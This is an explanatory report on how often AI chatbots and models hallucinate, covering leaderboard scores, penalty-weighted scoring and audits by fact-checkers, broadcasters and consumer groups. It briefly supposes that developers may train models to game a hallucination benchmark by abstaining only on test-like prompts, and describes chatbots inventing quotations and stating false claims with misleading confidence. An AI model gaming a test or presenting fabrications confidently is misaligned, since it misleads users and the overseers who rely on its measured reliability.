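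A model that can answer almost no questions can also have a very low rate if it declines to guess. The lowest rate on the September leaderboard of Artificial Analysis was 1%, for MiniCPM5-1B, a model with about a billion parameters. Other entries are implausible. In March 2026 the leaderboard showed 0% for the reasoning version of Claude 4.1 Opus, a model whose published rate had been 48%. The zero was probably a data error, since the lowest rate on the same list in April was 17%.

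### Results on the October 2026 questions

Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest net score on version 1.1. According to Artificial Analysis, it got 79% of the questions right and had a net score of 67, so it was wrong on about 12%. These figures put its hallucination rate at about 57%. The size of the improvement over Fable 5.1 is unknown because that model's results come from version 1. But most models did worse on the new questions, so a net score well above Fable 5.1's 43 almost certainly reflects real progress.

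Two of Google's models, Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon, have the lowest hallucination rate, at 4%. Even without a direct comparison with version 1, this is a very cautious result from a company whose leading model a year earlier guessed on nearly every question it could not answer. None of OpenAI's models, including GPT-6.2 Astra, ranks in the top three for net score, accuracy or hallucination rate.

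Whether Fable 5.2 or Argon is the better model depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. If Argon gets 48% of the questions right, then with a rate of 4% it would get about 2% wrong and leave nearly all the rest unanswered. The table gives each model's score per 100 questions when a right answer earns 1 point and a wrong one loses L points.

| Penalty for an error (L) | Fable 5.2 | Gemini 4 Argon |
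|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67 | 46 |
| 3 | 43 | 42 |
| 5 | 19 | 38 |
| 10 | −41 | 28 |

Fable 5.2 gives 31 more right answers than Argon and 10 more wrong ones, so Argon scores higher once the penalty for a wrong answer is more than about 3.1 times the credit for a right one. That penalty corresponds to a user who wants an answer only when the model is at least 76% sure. If Argon gets more than 48% right, it would overtake Fable 5.2 at a lower penalty, about 1.8 times the credit if it gets 60% right.

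A student preparing for a quiz would probably prefer Fable 5.2, and a pharmacist checking a dose would prefer Argon. The net score uses a penalty of 1 for wrong answers, which fits the student's needs better than the pharmacist's. The pharmacist could also state a high penalty in the prompt, but the models that Kalai and colleagues tested this way still guessed too often.

### Tests closer to ordinary use

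OpenAI has also tested its models on prompts like those ChatGPT users send. In its system card for GPT-5, released in August 2025, OpenAI reported that gpt-5-thinking with browsing made errors in 4.5% of its claims, compared with 12.7% for o3, and major errors in 4.8% of its responses, compared with 22.0% for o3. These are large improvements, although OpenAI chose the prompts and did the grading.

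OpenAI reported another drop with GPT-6 Astra but changed its figures twice after the launch. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, compared archived copies of the launch announcement. The first gave hallucination rates of 4.2% for Astra and 12.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. A few hours later the figures were 2% and 9.4%, and by the next day the original figures were back. Astra's rate was about 66% lower than Sol's in the original version and about 79% lower in the revised one.

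The absolute figures are less trustworthy. OpenAI cited noise of a few percentage points, which is as large as Astra's entire rate. Two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, told Forlini that Astra's system card gives hardly any details of the hallucination test and omits the number of questions. According to OpenAI's announcement, each score is also the best at any reasoning setting, so a ChatGPT user may get worse results.

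The 4.2% in OpenAI's test and the 51% in AA-Omniscience are consistent, because the AA-Omniscience figure leaves out the questions Astra got right and comes from questions chosen to be hard. Comparing Astra with Sol is more useful, and Astra did at least twice as well on both tests.

Harvey's legal tasks gave a similar result for GPT-6.2 Astra, which produced far fewer material hallucinations than Claude Fable 5.2. But according to Artificial Analysis's methodology page, the hallucination check covers false statements about the client's documents and ignores citations to cases and statutes, so a brief could contain an invented precedent and still pass. Another OpenAI model, GPT-6 Sol, does the checking.

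Long conversations remain difficult. *HalluHard* (2026) tests models over several turns on legal cases, research questions, medical guidelines and code, and requires them to cite sources. Claude Opus 4.5 with web search did best, and it still hallucinated about 30% of the time. A model with search may cite a real page for a claim the page doesn't contain. Astra and Gemini 4 came out after these tests and may do better, but the results show how much a test of single short questions can miss.

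### What caused the falls

Artificial Analysis created AA-Omniscience partly to change what developers do. In the launch announcement, Jackson and colleagues blamed accuracy-only scoring for encouraging guesses, and they published 600 of their questions to help developers build more reliable models. In January 2026, Artificial Analysis added the test to its Intelligence Index and removed MMLU-Pro, one of the benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues found in their audit gave no credit for abstaining.

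Developers can noticeably raise their index scores by reducing hallucination. Astra scored 6 points more than GPT-5.6 Sol in September 2026, when avoiding hallucination made up 5% of the index. The fall in the hallucination rate from 92% to 51% therefore accounted for about 2 of those 6 points. Without that fall, Astra would have scored about 51 and finished behind Claude Fable 5.1, instead of tying with it for first at 53.

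The reward is badly designed, though. Suppose a model gets 60 of 100 questions right, gets 20 wrong and abstains on 20. It gets 6 points for accuracy and 2.5 for its hallucination rate of 50%, a total of 8.5. If the developer then trains it to answer the 20 skipped questions correctly, its hallucination rate rises to 100% and its index total falls to 8, even though it gets more questions right and no more wrong. Giving the 15% weight to the net score instead would fix this.

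The timing partly supports the idea that the index changed developers' behaviour, but the index cannot be the whole explanation, because all four companies faced it and their rates did not all fall. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.20 appeared within about three months of January 2026 with much lower rates than their predecessors, and Astra and Gemini 4 followed later in the year. GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol also came out after January, but their rates were higher than GPT-5.1's. Anthropic's rates rose from Opus 4.8 to Opus 5 and from Fable 5 to Fable 5.1.

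Some of the progress also came too early for the index to have caused it. OpenAI reported the large drop from o3 to gpt-5-thinking three months before the test existed and five months before it joined the index. Claude 4.5 Haiku already had its 26% rate when Jackson and colleagues published their first results. These companies must have had other reasons to reduce fabrication, possibly including customer complaints, fear of lawsuits or their own researchers' priorities.

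Greater knowledge explains part of the fall in wrong answers, but much less for some models than for others. From GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra, wrong answers fell by about 20 per 100 questions and right answers rose by 4. Even if all 4 new right answers replaced wrong ones, the model must have abstained or answered only in part on the other 16 or so. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, knowledge explains none of the fall. From GPT-5 to GPT-5.5, right answers rose by 18 and wrong answers fell by 12, so greater knowledge could account for the whole fall.

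Jackson and colleagues found that accuracy clearly rose with size among open models, but larger models did not consistently have lower hallucination rates. Extra reasoning also seems to make little difference, at least among the higher settings. On the September leaderboard, Astra's net score was 44 at high effort and 43 at the next setting up. The sharp falls in hallucination rates therefore probably came from changes in training that made models more willing to abstain, as one would expect from the experiments with small open models.

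Outsiders don't know what those changes were. OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, credits years of work on pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment, so the model differs from its predecessor in many ways. OpenAI may have lowered the rate by rewarding abstention more, making its graders harder to fool or using better training data.

Developers may also have trained their models to do well on this test, though they do not appear to have trained them on the published questions. Across 86 models, Artificial Analysis found that scores on the public and private questions of version 1.1 differed by only 0.2 points on average. But a developer could teach a model to say "I don't know" whenever a prompt asks for a short fact and warns against wrong answers. That would raise scores equally on public and private questions, but it would not help someone asking for a legal brief.

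Gemini 4's 4% rate comes from a single test of short questions, so the model may be less cautious in longer work. Astra's improvement looks broader, since it also appears in OpenAI's internal test, and Astra's successor did well on Harvey's legal tasks.

Commercial pressure probably explains a substantial part of the recent shift towards abstaining. A lower hallucination rate now helps a model reach the top of a well-known ranking, and Google, xAI and OpenAI all cut their models' rates sharply after that became true. But customers and courts favour the same change, so the leaderboard's influence cannot be separated from theirs. A developer could separate them by publishing its reasons for a training change and a comparison of otherwise identical models trained with and without it, but none of the four companies appears to have done so.

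## Products in use: where confident fabrication persists

AA-Omniscience tests how a model handles short questions without web access. Most people use models through products that can search the web, and they may ask about a tax rate that changed last month or a candidate in a local election. Fact-checkers, broadcasters and consumer groups have tested such products on questions like these and found many wrong answers stated with no sign of doubt. The error was often an outdated fact or a false report from the web, though, rather than something the model had invented.

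### Old facts and local rules

For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, staff at the British fact-checking charity Full Fact put the same 22 questions to several leading chatbots every day for ten weeks in 2026. The questions ranged from simple facts to contested subjects such as voter ID and support for asylum seekers. Staff scored the replies by hand, partly on whether the chatbot communicated uncertainty and acknowledged its limits.

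The chatbots answered many of the questions reliably, and none repeated the central falsehood behind the more sensitive ones. But some presented outdated information as current or missed changes to policies or figures. Several gave a single rule for the whole UK when its four nations have different rules. That answer may be right for most readers, but without a caveat, those it is wrong for have no reason to check it. Full Fact's summary gives no percentage for these errors, so it is better evidence of where chatbots go wrong than of how often.

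Asking the same questions daily also revealed a handful of cases in which a chatbot clearly failed to give consistent answers, and one chatbot abandoned a coherent answer altogether. A single test would miss this inconsistency, so one correct answer tells a user less about a chatbot's reliability than they might think.

Chatbots did worse when the test started from a false claim. Full Fact's *A benchmark for AI to build trust* mentions an earlier trial of this kind, in which chatbots made dozens of major errors. Full Fact also found that xAI's Grok had identified a video of a fire in Glasgow as an incident in Tel Aviv.

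The British consumer group Which? found similar errors when it asked AI tools about money. Copilot and Google's AI Overviews quoted capital gains tax rates that had not applied since October 2024. ChatGPT directed people with lost pensions to a defunct service and recommended a savings product that had never existed. Gemini scored highest for accuracy, at 67%, and ChatGPT and Perplexity scored lowest, at 58%.

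American elections involve local rules, recent changes and candidates about whom little has been written. Innovating for the Public Good and Gardner (2026), in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information*, report on 151,872 answers from seven AI products about 63 closely fought races. Accuracy differed substantially between products, and answers to English and Spanish questions differed significantly. Just before the vote in November 2026, the Washington Post found AI-written voter guides that listed fictional races and put voters in the wrong congressional district, according to Tech Times UK's *AI Chatbots Are Making Up US Election Races* (2026). Some chatbots had picked up false information from websites that were themselves AI-generated.

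### What broadcasters found in news answers

*News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), by the BBC and the EBU, an association of public broadcasters, is one of the largest international audits of news answers. Journalists from 22 broadcasters in 18 countries collected and judged 2,709 answers from the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in May and June 2025. They used 30 questions that audiences had asked, so the questions weren't designed to be hard. But each prompt told the assistant to use the broadcaster's own reporting where possible, which probably made good sourcing more difficult.

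The journalists found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers, but a significant problem could be something other than fabrication, such as a missing link. Sourcing was the most common fault, at 31% of answers, and 20% had significant problems with accuracy.

The figures for direct quotations come closest to measuring fabrication. Of the 1,053 answers that included a quotation, 12% had significant problems with it, or about 5% of all answers. When asked about a strike by refuse collectors in Birmingham, Perplexity made up quotations from a trade union and the city council, and reworded one from the union's leader.

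The journalists found significant problems other than sourcing in 47% of answers about the death toll of the Myanmar earthquake, but in only 9% of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup. The death toll kept changing, and the assistants mixed articles from different dates. Copilot named Francis as the current pope and, in the same reply, gave the date of his death. When Finland's broadcaster asked why NASA astronauts had been stuck in space, Gemini denied that this had happened and suggested the user was thinking of a science-fiction film. Two astronauts had spent nine months on the space station instead of the planned eight days.

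The BBC had run a similar test in December 2024. The share of the BBC's own answers with a significant problem of any kind fell from 51% to 37% in about six months, and the share with significant accuracy problems fell from 31% to 25%. The BBC used paid versions of three of the four assistants in the first round and free versions in the second, so the comparison may understate the progress. ChatGPT ran on GPT-4o both times, and its accuracy did not improve.

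### Chatbots that no longer decline

Across the study, the assistants refused only 17 of 3,113 questions, or 0.5%, compared with 3% in the BBC's first round. EBU and BBC suggest that the assistants had become more willing to answer, whether or not they could answer well. But in the BBC's figures, Gemini became more accurate while refusing less. It accounted for 12 of the 13 refusals in the first round and none in the second, and its share of answers with significant accuracy problems fell from 46% to 25%.

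The main evidence for a trade-off is NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025). NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, regularly picks ten false claims spreading online and tests the major chatbots on each with three prompts. Euronews (2025) describes these as neutral, leading and malicious, so the test is meant to be hard. The share of accurate replies below is the remainder after subtracting the other two shares.

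| Reply | August 2024 | August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated the false claim | 18% | 35% |
| Declined to answer | 31% | 0% |
| Corrected the false claim | 51% | 65% |

Between 2024 and 2025, the chatbots went from declining nearly a third of the prompts to answering all of them. Per 100 prompts, they gave 14 more accurate replies and 17 more false ones. Whether that was an improvement depends on the penalty for errors. If an accurate reply earns 1 point and a false one loses 1, the chatbots scored 33 in 2024 and 30 in 2025. If a false reply loses 3 points, the scores are −3 and −40. NewsGuard (2025) also reports a failure rate that counts refusals as failures, which fell from 49% to 35%.

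The evidence that false claims doubled is weaker than it looks, because it compares two single months in which NewsGuard tested different claims. In June 2025, chatbots repeated false claims in 28% of replies and declined to answer in 12%. The figures were 20% and 5% in July (NewsGuard's *July 2025 — AI False Claim Monitor* (2025)), and 35% and 0% in August. Refusals fell fairly steadily, but the models cannot have changed enough in a month to explain a jump in false claims from 20% to 35%, so the choice of claims must matter a great deal.

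By January 2026 the chatbots had made no clear progress. NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) reports a rate of more than 28% for 11 chatbots, including one running on ChatGPT-5.2. The rate was about the same in June 2025.

A later test had more encouraging results. For NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), the American broadcaster and NewsGuard wrote 30 questions about 15 false stories spread by Russia, China and Iran. In July 2026 they put the questions to the six chatbots most used in the United States, all with web access. On average, the chatbots corrected the false story about three quarters of the time. This does not establish an improvement on the earlier rounds, because the test used no malicious prompts and left out several less popular chatbots.

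NPR also ran the same questions through ordinary search engines, counting a search as a failure if the only relevant links on the first page repeated the falsehood. By that standard, the chatbots failed less often than ordinary search, while the AI summaries at the top of search pages failed more often. Google's summaries corrected most of the false stories, and Bing's failed to correct most of them. After NPR sent Microsoft the questions Bing had got wrong, Bing stopped showing AI summaries for them. Microsoft may also have made wider changes, but removing summaries only for questions a journalist has reported would not prevent errors about other false stories.

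A chatbot that repeats a false report it found online has failed to express doubt, even though it didn't invent the error. When NPR asked whether thousands of Ukrainian soldiers treated in France had stayed there illegally, Meta AI attributed the claim to a report in the French magazine *Le Point*. The magazine had published no such report; the story came from a video that imitated it. Meta AI said it could find no official confirmation, but only in the sixth paragraph, so a reader who stopped earlier would have seen only the false claim and its attribution to *Le Point*.

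A linked source may not support the claim, either. NPR cites a study from Washington University in St. Louis in which the cited pages did not support about one in nine claims in Google's AI Overviews. A small fraction of those claims were fabricated, and the rest lacked a citation.

### When the documents do not contain the answer

Many businesses use products that answer questions from the company's own files. Buyers want these products to decline when the files don't contain the answer, but ordinary accuracy scores don't measure that. In August 2026, do Rosario, Younes and Pires tested whether three commercial products decline in such cases (*Why RAGs Hallucinate*, 2026). All three researchers work for CustomGPT.ai, which sells one of the products. They released their logs so others can check the results.

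They took 1,000 questions from SimpleQA Verified, a cleaned-up version of the set of short factual questions that Kalai and colleagues used, and collected one web page for each. The questions are hard to answer from memory but should be easy with the right page. When the researchers checked the pages, they found that 18 did not contain the answer. They kept these pages to test whether a product would decline to answer. They asked each question three times, which gave 54 trials of this kind per product.

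| Product | Right | Wrong | Declined | Answered when the page lacked the answer | Of those, wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (GPT-5.4) | 95% | 2% | 3% | 12 of 54 | 6 |
| Google (Gemini 3 Flash) | 97% | 3% | 0.2% | 53 of 54 | 20 |
| CustomGPT.ai (Claude Sonnet 4.6) | 87% | 2% | 11% | 9 of 54 | 3 |
| GPT-5.4 with no documents | 29% | 55% | 16% | – | – |

Giving the model documents reduced wrong answers from 55% to 2% or 3%, a far larger effect than any difference between the products. When the documents lacked the answer, Google's product nearly always gave one anyway, although its instructions included wording for declining. CustomGPT.ai's product declined most of the time without such an instruction. The test had only 18 questions, too few to distinguish CustomGPT.ai's product from OpenAI's, but the gap between Google's product and the other two is too large to be chance.

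Do Rosario and colleagues count every answer to the 18 questions as a violation, even a correct one drawn from the model's training data. By this count, Google's product had a violation rate of 98%. Its rate of wrong answers on those trials was 37%, compared with 11% for OpenAI's and 6% for CustomGPT.ai's. The stricter count makes sense for a business with private files, because a model would have to make up any answer about a contract that wasn't in its training data. However, the researchers did not test private files.

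They also scored the products with a penalty of 4 points per error, which makes answering worthwhile only above 80% confidence. The products were not told about the penalty. OpenAI's came first, then Google's, then CustomGPT.ai's. At a penalty of 9, CustomGPT.ai's product overtakes Google's in the published ranking, but only because correct answers from memory count as errors. If they counted as correct, Google's would stay ahead, with about 0.70 points per question to CustomGPT.ai's 0.67.

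Outside the 18 questions, nearly all the wrong answers from the Google and CustomGPT.ai products came with retrieved material. Usually, the product had found a passage that did not settle the question and answered anyway. CustomGPT.ai's product mostly declined to answer when its search returned nothing, which is easier to recognise than an inadequate passage. These results come from fast settings with little or no reasoning, and Google has since released Gemini 4, which is much more cautious on AA-Omniscience.

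### Why audits look worse than developers' figures

The audits cover different products, and they differ in who chose the questions and how hard those questions were meant to be. The table also includes a study of news questions, *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (Suzgun, Shen and colleagues, 2026).

| Audit | Who chose the questions | Meant to be hard? | What they tested |
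|---|---|---|---|
| Full Fact | Fact-checkers | Some simple, some contested | Several leading chatbots, 2026 |
| EBU and BBC | Broadcasters, from audience questions | No | Four free assistants, mid-2025 |
| NewsGuard | NewsGuard, from false claims online | Yes | 10 chatbots, including ChatGPT-5, August 2025 |
| NPR | NPR and NewsGuard, from state propaganda | Yes | Six chatbots and three search summaries, July 2026 |
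| Do Rosario and colleagues | Taken from an existing test | Yes from memory, no with the right page | Three retrieval products, August 2026 |
| Suzgun and colleagues | Researchers, from that day's BBC news | Precise details, but multiple choice | Six chatbots, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, February 2026 |

Most of the gap between the broadcasters' 45% and the 4.8% of gpt-5-thinking responses with major errors in OpenAI's system card comes from comparing different measures and different models. The broadcasters found significant accuracy problems in 20% of answers, with all four assistants between 18% and 22%. The free ChatGPT they tested ran on GPT-4o, and OpenAI's own major-error figure for GPT-4o with browsing was 20.6%. The questions and graders were different, so such a close match is partly luck, but the audit and the developer broadly agree about the older model. OpenAI released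 gpt-5-thinking about two months after the broadcasters collected their answers.

An audit of free versions can therefore be accurate about what most people were using even if the developer's claims about its best model are also accurate. Free versions do not always catch up. Liu and colleagues found that fake legal citations were becoming more common again in the free version of ChatGPT.

How a study defines failure can affect its results even more than which version of a chatbot it tests. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) describes a study by the company Forum AI in which four chatbots failed on 90% of election questions, but that figure includes answers marked down for bias or their choice of sources. Nearly 36% of answers contained at least one factual error. The Star's *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead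 of US midterms* (2026) reports that the chatbots often gave their inaccurate or biased answers with misleading confidence.

Suzgun and colleagues got much better results with news questions a few months earlier. They asked 2,100 questions over 14 days about stories published the same day, and Stanford HAI reports top scores of 95.6% for Gemini 3 Flash and 95.0% for Grok 4. The multiple-choice format must have helped, because a chatbot picking from a list cannot invent a candidate or a quotation. The systems did worst on news in Hindi, where they often relied on English pages instead of local reporting.

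Google objected that questions like those in NPR's test are rare and unlike normal use. That is a good reason not to treat the test's failure rate as the error rate of an average search. But someone who asks about a new rumour, a local election or a recently changed benefit needs to know how the product handles that kind of question, and an average over everyday searches would hide this. Suppose 1% of questions are of this kind, and a product gets 30% of them wrong and 2% of the others. Its overall error rate is under 2.3%, and users can't tell from its tone which kind of question they have asked.
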